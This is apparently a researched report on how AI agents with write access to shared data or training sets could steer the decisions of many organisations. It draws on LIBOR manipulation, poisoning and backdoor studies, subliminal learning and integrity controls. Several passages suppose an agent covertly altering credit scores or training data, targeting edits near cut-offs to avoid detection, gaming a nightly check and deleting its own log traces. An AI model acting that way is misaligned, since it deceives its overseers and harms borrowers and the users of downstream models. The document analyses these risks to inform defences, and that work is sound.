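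## Altered data that trains other AI systems

Some of the data that AI agents handle will later be used to train other AI models. Training data is a shared input, like a credit score, but its effects are less direct. A false balance changes decisions about one borrower, while an altered training document slightly changes a model and so can affect everyone who uses it. Because many developers draw on the same collections, one alteration could reach several models.

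### How data gets into a model

A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and publishes the copies, supplies 97% of the documents in the open collection Dolma 3 and all of those in another, FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Developers use programs to reduce each page to plain text and discard pages that look like junk, and they sometimes have a model rewrite the rest. In a later stage, post-training, they turn the model into an assistant using smaller curated sets, such as example answers from contractors. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how models themselves now write training text, filter web collections,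 label which of two answers is better and judge other models' output.

Common Crawl is a shared data processor, and an agent that filters or writes training data can indirectly change the models trained on that data.

### Lists that point to changing pages

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to publish copies. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled.

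Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could cheaply change the training data that developers download. Some domain names that hosted images in the LAION-400M dataset had expired, so anyone could buy them. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images.

The researchers bought a few lapsed web addresses and returned an error message to every request for an image, so nobody downloaded altered data from them. Within six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that someone could have corrupted. To measure the possible effect, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model mislabelled an image they had chosen in advance. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of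 a real attack and found none.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site, as the vandalised New York label stayed in Mapbox's copy of the map. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, though blocks and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

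The researchers warned the maintainers of all the datasets they studied. Six datasets, including four LAION lists, now come with a hash of each image, so a developer can discard any image that has changed since the maintainer recorded it. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they received. However, three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged its own weakness.

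Strict checking also discards usable images, because websites resize and recompress images for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have lost 62% of the available images.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only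 when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion for the largest model:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the result was similar. The researchers also added a backdoor to finished models through further training. The number of altered examples again mattered more than their share, even when the researchers used 100 times as much clean data.

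Writing gibberish on cue is a narrow behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The near-constant number of documents also doesn't apply to lowering a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general performance worsened as the corrupted share of the text grew.

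### What survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text that included some altered documents, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when it encountered a trigger.

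The backdoor survived, but its strength depended heavily on how much of the pretraining text was altered. When altered documents made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of the test prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate fell to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run with a rare trigger. A trigger made of more ordinary text worked on 92.7% of prompts when 0.1% of the text was altered, but the researchers didn't test it at lower percentages.

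The altered models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A developer who checked only average performance would miss the backdoor, just as a lender who checked only its average score would miss 20 borrowers whose data had been altered.

Someone who wanted to steer decisions might prefer a general bias to a fixed command. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When altered text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. After ordinary post-training, the difference fell from 19 percentage points to less than 3. In the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, it fell from 18.6 points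 to 7.4.

Larger models therefore lost more of the general bias in post-training, whereas larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments showed stronger backdoors. The experiments differed in many ways, but one possible reason for the contrast is that post-training data often includes questions similar to asking for a comparison of two companies, but almost never includes a rare trigger. If so, developers are more likely to remove a bias that affects every user than a behaviour that affects only a few.

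Altered text also has to get into the training data in the first place. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for text that an outsider posts in the public comments of a web page. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they altered in a simulation, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

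At that rate, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 altered ones into the final collection. Rewriting the text with a model wouldn't remove the problem, because about two thirds of the false claims survived it. An agent that could write to the collection after the last filter would face none of these obstacles, and changing 250 documents would be a small edit.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

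In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no visible sign of it, unlike a document full of gibberish, which a careful reader could recognise as suspicious. They called this effect subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal.

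In the original experiments, the preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly affects the numbers it writes. A student with the same base can best imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so a student with a different base may not pick up the preference.

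Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was a fragile product of one training method, in which developers leave the model's own parameters unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% with the same general instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions.

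Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account. They trained student models on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. But full retraining could also transfer the preference with far more data. A developer therefore can't assume that a large dataset from a biased teacher is safer than a small one.

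In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. They used small models that differed in starting parameters, the order of pretraining data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs |
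|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect of the numbers therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one. Preferences passed between different models more readily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, with transfer in 26 of 30 pairs. This matters mainly to developers who use one model to train another, because someone who buys finished text doesn't normally receive those probabilities.

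*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with the same base can pass on more consequential traits than a love of owls. One teacher model was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists learned part of this rule, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Both experiments gave students the teacher's probabilities as well as its numbers, and the results were sensitive to the set-up. But text alone was enough to transfer a skill. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

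An agent could pass on a trait in this way without intending to. If a supplier generated training examples with a model that tended to cheat, a customer's model built on the same base model might pick up the tendency from them, and the customer could read every example without finding anything wrong.

Better defences are at an early stage. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard audits of the data would miss the signal. They found a more promising clue in the changes the data would make to a model's parameters, which correlated with the teacher's trait. Another possible defence is data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concluded that it is unreliable for this purpose. Developers could also choose a teacher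 with a different base model, which would usually weaken the effect but might not eliminate it.

### How this differs from altering business data

Suppose an agent wanted lenders to refuse people who had recently moved house. At the invented credit-score supplier, it could change the matching rule and affect applications the next day. If it altered training data instead, a developer would have to collect the data, train a model on it and release the model. A lender would then have to choose that model and let it influence loan decisions. This could take months or years, and each step could fail.

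Altered training data is also harder to target at a particular borrower or lender. An agent at the supplier can choose the borrower, the lender and the number of points, but someone who alters web pages can't choose which developers will use them or which companies will buy the resulting models. A backdoor can be built to act only on a specific trigger, but it would affect the intended borrower only if the trigger appeared in that borrower's file. An agent inside a developer's data team could target its changes better because it would know which model the data was for. Even then, a biased model would only make a refusal more likely, whereas a score of 655 always fails a cutoff of 660.

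The damage is also harder to undo. A supplier that finds a false score can correct the record and resend it, but a trained model has no single record to correct. Graf and colleagues note that the developer may have to retrain it from scratch. More training on clean data might remove a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

For these reasons, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do than to guarantee clean data. A company can limit the agent's permissions, for example, or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures could stop an agent from running a harmful program, but they would not reveal bias in a model's loan advice.

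Altered business data can become training data for other AI systems. In 2022, Equifax gave lenders some wrong credit scores over three weeks. If a lender had trained its own model on those scores, the model might have kept making the same mistake even if Equifax had corrected every score.

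## When altered data steers the decisions of many organisations

The sixth premise is that the changes steer decisions. Altered data that only disrupts decisions or makes them worse at random would not satisfy it.

### Disruption, degradation and steering

Disruption stops or delays decisions, as when the invented credit-score supplier sends nothing for a day. Degradation makes decisions worse without favouring an outcome, as when an agent raises some scores and lowers others at random. Steering pushes decisions towards an outcome someone wants, such as fewer loans in one city or more customers for one lender.

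An agent can steer decisions by altering data only if the recipients respond predictably. A lender that approves every applicant with a credit score of 660 or above is easy to predict, but an investment manager who weighs a risk figure against other evidence may ignore a false figure or react in a way no outsider could foresee.

The effects also have to add up in one direction. If half of the lenders tightened their rules when scores fell and the other half loosened them, the total number of loans might barely change.

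Finally, the false value has to last until someone acts on it. A car lender decides within minutes, but a mortgage lender that checks the score again before completing the loan might get a corrected one. Correcting a borrower's score doesn't cancel a more expensive loan she has already signed for elsewhere.

### How many loans a three-point drop changes

If an agent takes three points off every score, a single lender needs almost nine months to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Most decisions stay the same in that time because, with a cut-off of 660, only applicants who should have scored 660, 661 or 662 are wrongly refused loans.

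If scores follow a bell curve, the share of decisions that change is approximately:

share = (d / s) × 0.399 × e^(−z²/2)

Here *d* is the drop, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *z* is the distance between the cut-off and the average, measured in standard deviations. The number 0.399 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. With *d* = 3, *s* = 100 and the cut-off at the average, the share is 0.03 × 0.399, or about 1.2%. Lenders use the supplier's score for 500,000 decisions a month, so about 6,000 would change each month, or 12 per lender. Over nine months, the total would exceed 50,000.

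The share falls as the cut-off moves away from the average, because fewer applicants have scores near it:

| Distance from cut-off to average | Share of decisions that change | Decisions changed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.2% | 6,000 |
| 54 points | 1.0% | 5,200 |
| 100 points | 0.7% | 3,600 |
| 200 points | 0.2% | 800 |

The second row matches a lender with a cut-off of 660 whose applicants average 714, like the US population.

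All of these changes are refusals. If the agent instead raised half of the scores by three points and lowered the other half by three, about 6,000 decisions would change with the cut-off at the average, but 3,000 of them would be new approvals. The lenders would make as many mistakes as in the first case, but they would grant the same number of loans as with unaltered scores. This would be degradation rather than steering, so a count of wrong decisions can't prove steering.

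Human review can reduce the number of changed decisions, but only if the reviewers have good evidence of their own. Suppose the average is 660 and loan officers decide every application that scores from 640 to 679, using bank statements and ignoring the score. A three-point drop then matters only at the two ends of that range. Applicants who should have scored 640 to 642 are refused automatically instead of reviewed, and those who should have scored 680 to 682 are reviewed instead of approved automatically. Each group is about 1.2% of applicants. If officers would approve 10% of the lower group and 90% of the upper one, about 1,200 decisions a month change, a fifth of the original number. If they would approve half of each group, the total is back to almost 6,000.

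An agent that knew the cut-offs could cause the same 6,000 refusals with far fewer edits. It would lower about 12 of each lender's 1,000 scores by three points, which would reduce each lender's average by only 0.036 points. This largely removes the tension between the fourth premise and the sixth, because a small change can still be decisive if it affects applicants just above the cut-off. To avoid leaving a visible gap there, though, the agent would have to leave some of those applicants' scores unchanged or spread its edits over a wider range of scores.

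### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates that banks helped to calculate, and some banks manipulated it. Contracts around the world used it as a reference. A company might borrow at LIBOR plus 0.2%, for example, so its payments rose and fell with the published rate. The CFTC (2012), the US futures regulator, cited industry figures of about $350 trillion in swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) and $10 trillion in loans linked to LIBOR.

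Each morning, a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. Thomson Reuters, a data company, collected the estimates, checked them for gross errors and calculated the Libor interest rate. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the British regulator's decision against Barclays, the dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

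Discarding the extremes limits one bank's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, demonstrated this with the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when seven banks submitted estimates and the calculation dropped one at each end. Suppose the lowest bank had submitted a figure as high as the highest bank's. Its figure would still have been outside the average, but the next-lowest estimate, 3.99%, would have dropped out and the previous highest, 4.03%, would have come in. The average of the middle five would then have risen by:

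(4.03 − 3.99) / 5 = 0.008 percentage points

That is 0.8 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Eisl and colleagues repeated the exercise for each day from January 2005 to June 2012 and found that a larger panel gave each bank less influence:

| Rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks together |
|---|---|---|---|
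| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| Euribor, the equivalent euro rate | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

Taking the median estimate instead of the trimmed average would have reduced the effect by about a third.

Barclays traders held contracts whose value depended on these rates, and they knew each day how much they would gain or lose if a rate moved by one basis point. They asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's estimates to raise or lower them. The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. In the 111 it analysed, the bank's submission was consistent with the request about 70% of the time. One submitter said he moved his figures by one or two basis points.

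In March 2006, a trader asked for a low three-month dollar rate because the desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on that day's figure. The submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% where 4.91% was correct. If both figures were among the middle eight, the change lowered the published rate by an eighth of a basis point. Over three months, that is worth about $250,000 on $80 billion:

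$80 billion × 0.00125% × 1/4 = $250,000

The trader had also hoped that Barclays' estimate would be low enough for the calculation to exclude it. An excluded estimate can still move the average, as the Australian example shows.

These contracts met all the conditions for steering. A formula set the payments from the rate, so the response was perfectly predictable. The false figure only had to last until that day's rate came out. The traders also made sure that the effects added up for them. At least one would shout across the trading floor to check that no colleague wanted the rate to move the other way.

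Fortune's *Barclays settles allegations that it manipulated key lending rates* (2012) noted that the traders sometimes wanted LIBOR higher and sometimes lower, and that the cost to borrowers was unclear. A household with a LIBOR-linked mortgage might have overpaid one month and underpaid another. The traders could profit both times because they knew whether their own contracts would gain from a higher or lower rate.

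Barclays had a second motive. The CFTC found that from August 2007 to early 2009, during the financial crisis, senior managers had the bank's submitters give artificially low estimates so that it would not look short of money. This was a different kind of steering, aimed at what investors and journalists believed about the bank.

### Who gained from LIBOR, and how it came out

Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, estimated that LIBOR manipulation from 2001 to 2010 added $15.39 billion to the market value of the five banks that later paid the largest penalties. Their own submissions accounted for $4.15 billion of this. The rest came from other banks' manipulation, because banks with similar contracts gained from the same movements in LIBOR, even without an agreement between them. The estimate is based on how the banks' share prices responded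 to LIBOR, so it is much less certain than a figure from trading records would be. By August 2017, nine banks had paid nearly $9 billion in penalties.

The Wall Street Journal published the first allegations in 2008, at least three years after the Barclays requests began. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the authorities at first played them down, and investigations intensified only in 2010 and 2011. Barclays introduced no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and in June 2012 it became the first bank to settle. Gandhi and colleagues found no evidence of manipulation for profit after 2010, even though the method of calculating the rate didn't change until 2013.

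The delay is striking because market-data services published each bank's estimates every day. But honest estimates also differed. The gap between the highest and lowest dollar estimates averaged 12.38 basis points, so a change of one or two did not stand out. Eisl and colleagues considered it "virtually impossible" to prove manipulation from the submissions alone. Investigators relied on emails, instant messages and phone calls.

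*The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* compared LIBOR with other short-term rates and found that it moved far away from them starting in mid-2007. The timing fits the artificially low submissions made during the crisis, though the crisis itself also disrupted lending between banks. The divergence fits the traders' requests less well, because those requests had begun more than two years earlier and pushed the rate in both directions.

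Deciding which submissions were false has also been difficult. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) quashed the convictions of the traders Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo because the judges had misdirected the juries. A bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and several figures could be reasonable. The Hayes judge had told jurors that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine, but they should have decided for themselves whether it was the submitter's real opinion. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

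The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent. Many figures in a data pipeline are estimates, such as those for a missing balance or the value of an asset that rarely trades. An agent that always picked the lowest reasonable estimate for one group of borrowers could steer decisions without entering any figure that anyone could prove false.

LIBOR differs from the claim about AI agents because the data was altered by the banks that supplied it, rather than by the shared data processor, Thomson Reuters. Someone with write access at Thomson Reuters could have changed the published rate without having to get past the trimming of extreme estimates. But anyone could have caught this by recalculating the rate from the published estimates, so the system was fairly well protected against a false calculation, though not against false inputs. Lenders usually can't recalculate a credit score to check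 it.

### When many organisations use one algorithm

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their work is mostly about unintentional errors, but it helps show when the effects of a shared error accumulate.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both made their own rankings.

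For example, suppose A is the best of three candidates, B the second-best and C the worst, and a ranking method produces the six possible orders with these frequencies:

| Order | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times in 21 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If both firms use the same ranking, A goes without a job whenever it puts her last, which happens 3 times in 21, or about 14%. If each firm makes its own equally accurate ranking, A misses out about 12% of the time, because the second firm may rank her higher than the first did. A shared algorithm can make up for the loss of that second opinion if it is much more accurate, but may not if it is only slightly more accurate.

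In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both lenders would wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants. If both actually wrongly refuse the same 4%, the measure is 4.

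The experiments compared models trained on the same records with models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models more likely to fail the same people, while their average accuracy stayed almost the same. A regulator who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the difference. The models performed different tasks, such as predicting whether a loan was good and whether it was large, so they only roughly represented competing lenders. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were more likely to fail the same people than models built on a shared foundation model.

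*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a shared dataset that contains nobody from a small group of qualified people. Every model trained on it may reject members of that group, and training more models on the same data doesn't help. In the worst case, only more data helps. A false record in a shared database could cause a similar problem.

Raghavan has since qualified the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm doesn't exclude more people when the number of places is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm does increase the number of people rejected everywhere if each employer accepts anyone above a fixed score. If five lenders each refuse 30% of applicants using the same score and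 cut-off, all five refuse the same 30%, but with five fully independent scores, only about 0.2% of applicants are refused by every lender.

Hedden and Raghavan consider lending closer to the case with fixed places, because creditors have a roughly set amount to lend. This limits how far a uniform change in scores can steer lenders. If every score dropped by three points, lenders with a cut-off of 660 would approve fewer loans. If they then had money left over, they might lower the cut-off to 657 and unknowingly undo the whole change.

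The argument is much less reassuring when the change is targeted. If an agent lowered the scores of people who had recently moved house, lenders could make as many loans as before but give more of them to people who had not moved. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm would probably exclude different people than many algorithms would. Someone trying to steer decisions may care more about who gets the loans than how many are made.

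### Would outcomes expose the bad data?

One objection to the sixth premise is that organisations eventually learn whether their decisions were right. A weather service can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather, and a lender finds out which borrowers repay. If false data led to bad results, someone would investigate.

Checking data against outcomes works well when the outcome arrives quickly and for every case. In lending, it mainly reveals inflated scores. If an agent raises the scores of unsound borrowers, they default and the losses appear in the lender's accounts, though perhaps years later. If it lowers the scores of sound borrowers, the lender refuses them and never learns that they would have repaid. LIBOR offered even less feedback, because the banks were estimating what a loan would cost, often without taking one out.

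Hedden and Raghavan found a related problem in simulations where people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could lead them all to avoid the better option, so they gathered no evidence that would change their minds. Separate groups were more likely to produce enough evidence together to identify the better option.

A lender can get some of the missing feedback by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off. Large online platforms do something similar when they deliberately show users options that the platforms rate lower. The sample would reveal a large, lasting error in the scores. Detecting a three-point error would take an enormous number of loans, because people who should have scored 662 repay at almost the same rate as people who should have scored 659.

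### Do different uses cancel out?

Organisations also use the same data in different ways. One lender requires a credit score of 620, another requires 700, and some combine the score with income. Competitors may also profit from each other's mistakes. A false figure could therefore change decisions in many different ways, with little overall effect.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide some support for this in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. They simulated a market in which 50 companies used AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to choose among 20 freight carriers each day for 30 days. On the first day, one carrier attracted up to 76% of the requests. It couldn't carry that much, so it turned loads away and raised its price, and some of the demand moved to other carriers. Showing the models how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the remaining concentration by a third.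 Dividing the companies among the three developers' models had no clear effect.

Prices and capacity limits can therefore undo part of a shared bias. But effects cancel only if users respond in opposite directions, and different cut-offs aren't enough to make that happen. If scores drop, the lender with a cut-off of 620 refuses people who had scored just above 620, and the one with a cut-off of 700 refuses those who had scored just above 700. Neither approves anyone because of a lower score, so the refusals add up even though they fall on different borrowers.

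Competition offers better protection. A lender that judges applicants from bank statements could profitably lend to sound borrowers whom other lenders had refused. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about employers, who gain by finding good candidates that everyone else's algorithm has missed. A large distortion would attract such competitors, but one that leads to the refusal of 12 applicants in 1,000 might not be worth the effort to find, and those borrowers could still pay more.

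The gains and losses from altered data most plausibly cancel out in financial markets, where a false price that hurts the buyer helps the seller. But even there, someone who chooses the false figure can take the winning side in advance, as the traders who manipulated LIBOR did.

### A simpler route to influence

An AI system trying to influence decisions might not need to alter data, because many people and companies already ask such systems what to do. A model that recommends a carrier, a supplier or a loan can influence the choice without write access to any data. In the freight simulation, the models sent most of the first day's business to one carrier even though nobody had falsified its record.

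This objection is strong for choices that people delegate to a model, and it makes altered data a less likely method there. It is weaker where no model gives advice. The car lender's rule compares a score with 660, so only the score can change the result. Advice also comes from one model at a time, and the recipient can read it, keep a copy and ask another model. A false score reaches every lender that buys it, whichever model or person makes the decision.

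The two routes also overlap, because an adviser depends on the data it reads. Ezaki and colleagues changed what the freight platform showed the models without changing the models themselves. With two of the three developers' models, concentration rose steeply once the platform showed each company more than about ten carriers. Whoever controlled the list of carriers therefore had influence over the models' advice.

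### Outages and owners

A rival view is that altered data could steer decisions, but outages and the people who own these systems matter more. Outages are common, and they affect every customer at once. A day without scores would delay about 17,000 decisions at the supplier's lenders, while a three-point drop in scores would change about 200 a day. Lenders can make most of the delayed decisions correctly the next day, whereas a borrower who was wrongly refused may never find out. Lenders can also see an outage and prepare for it, though a long one could stop lending altogether.

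The case for worrying about owners is even stronger. People manipulated LIBOR, and at Barclays some of the instructions came from senior managers. An owner doesn't need to evade the company's controls, because it can change them. It can also steer decisions openly, by giving a factor more weight in the formula or raising prices for some customers, and much of this may be legal.

On present evidence, the rival view is right about which problem is larger. In the well-documented LIBOR case, people steered a shared interest-rate benchmark for years, while there is no public case of an AI agent steering a shared number for its own ends. But LIBOR is the best evidence for the sixth premise, since it shows that changes of a basis point or two can redirect money across many organisations.

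Replacing the traders with an AI agent would mainly make the manipulation harder to detect. Traders at Barclays couldn't submit the bank's estimates themselves, so they had to ask colleagues, and investigators found the requests years later. An agent with write access to a shared data processor could alter the data without asking anyone, so investigators might have no requests to find.

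## Limits on who can change data, and how bad data is recalled

A supplier can restrict who changes its data and how, and prepare to recall bad data that is released despite those limits. These controls matter most when the person or program making a change is authorized to make it, because signatures offer little protection in that case.

### The Clark and Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published the best-known model of such controls in 1987. Military computer security at the time focused mostly on who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about fraud and error in their records, and that accountants already knew how to limit both. A workshop met that October in response to their paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer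 Information Systems*.

Under the model, users can change important data only by running procedures that someone has certified to keep the records valid, much as a bookkeeper enters every payment in two accounts so that the books balance. The model also divides each job among several people. When a company buys parts, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so no single employee can pay for parts that never arrived. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it on live data.

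The computer enforces this with a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Every procedure also writes to a log that users can extend but not edit, with enough detail to reconstruct the change. At the invented credit-score supplier, the list might look like this:

| User | Permitted procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Import agent | Load a bank's signed file | That bank's balances |
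| Cleaning agent | Propose a correction, with evidence | List of pending corrections |
| Data officer | Approve or reject a correction | Pending list and balances |
| Modelling agent | Write a new scoring formula | Test copy of the formula |
| Release manager | Put a tested formula into use | Live formula |

Nobody on the list can simply change $1,200 to $1,900. The model would also have made it harder for an agent to pass the nightly check by quietly filling gaps with last month's balances. The supplier could offer a gap-filling procedure that always marks the figure as an estimate, and the check could count estimates as missing.

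The Clark-Wilson model assumes that the certified procedures are correct and that people don't collude. Clark and Wilson suggested assigning people at random, so that two dishonest employees couldn't count on working together. AI agents can weaken this protection even without colluding, because two agents that run the same AI model can make the same mistake.

### Agents that can only propose changes

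An agent that corrects balances doesn't need access to the scoring formula or the name of the lender that will receive a score. Removing a permission is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it, but it can stop the agent from doing useful work. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, cites an agent design with provable security that completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter hidden malicious instructions. Without the defence, the figure was 84%. Zhang also warns against letting a model set permissions, unless only changes that narrow them take effect automatically.

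An agent can still work freely on a copy, because the live table stays the same until someone accepts the changes. Some databases can create a copy with little extra storage by recording only its differences from the original. Zhang recommends putting the strictest checks at "commit points", where a change becomes permanent or a result leaves the system.

An approval can go out of date. Suppose the data officer approves a correction on Monday, the bank sends a new file on Tuesday, and the system applies the correction on Wednesday. By then, the officer's decision is based on old evidence. Some recent designs would block the change unless the data and policy behind the approval are still the same.

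The log also needs protection from the agent, because research that Zhang cites found that agents can be led to delete the traces of their own work. The database should therefore write the log itself and keep it where the agent has no write access. The log should also store the model's output, because an investigator may be unable to reproduce it. In one report, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers.

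### When approval becomes a formality

A critic could object that people will approve whatever an agent proposes once there are enough proposals. Suppose the supplier's agents propose 10,000 corrections a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open the bank's record and compare the figures, checking them all takes 333 hours, which is a day's work for about 42 full-time reviewers. Two reviewers could finish in a day by spending five seconds on each correction, without time to open the records.

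This objection deserves to be taken seriously. Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 map changes a day when a reviewer approved the slur that its software had flagged. Engineers at Meta silenced an alarm that went off too often. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people can't keep a close watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Zhang cites that paper and a 2024 study in which analysts missed plausible-looking errors in data analyses done with AI. Designs that force people to think before accepting a suggestion reduce overreliance but make the software harder to use.

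Replacing the reviewer with an AI model creates a different problem, because elaborate writing can mislead the model. In one set of tests that Zhang describes, AI judges' rate of confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when the wrong answers were elaborately written. An agent that attaches a long, fluent justification to a bad correction might therefore get it approved more often, even without intending to deceive anyone.

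The objection is strongest when people have to approve everything. If banks signed the balances they sent, a program could accept any correction that matched the bank's signed figure. If that settled 98% of the proposals, 200 a day would remain, and four reviewers could divide these between them and spend ten minutes on each. Changes to the scoring formula are much rarer and affect every borrower, so the supplier has time to review them slowly.

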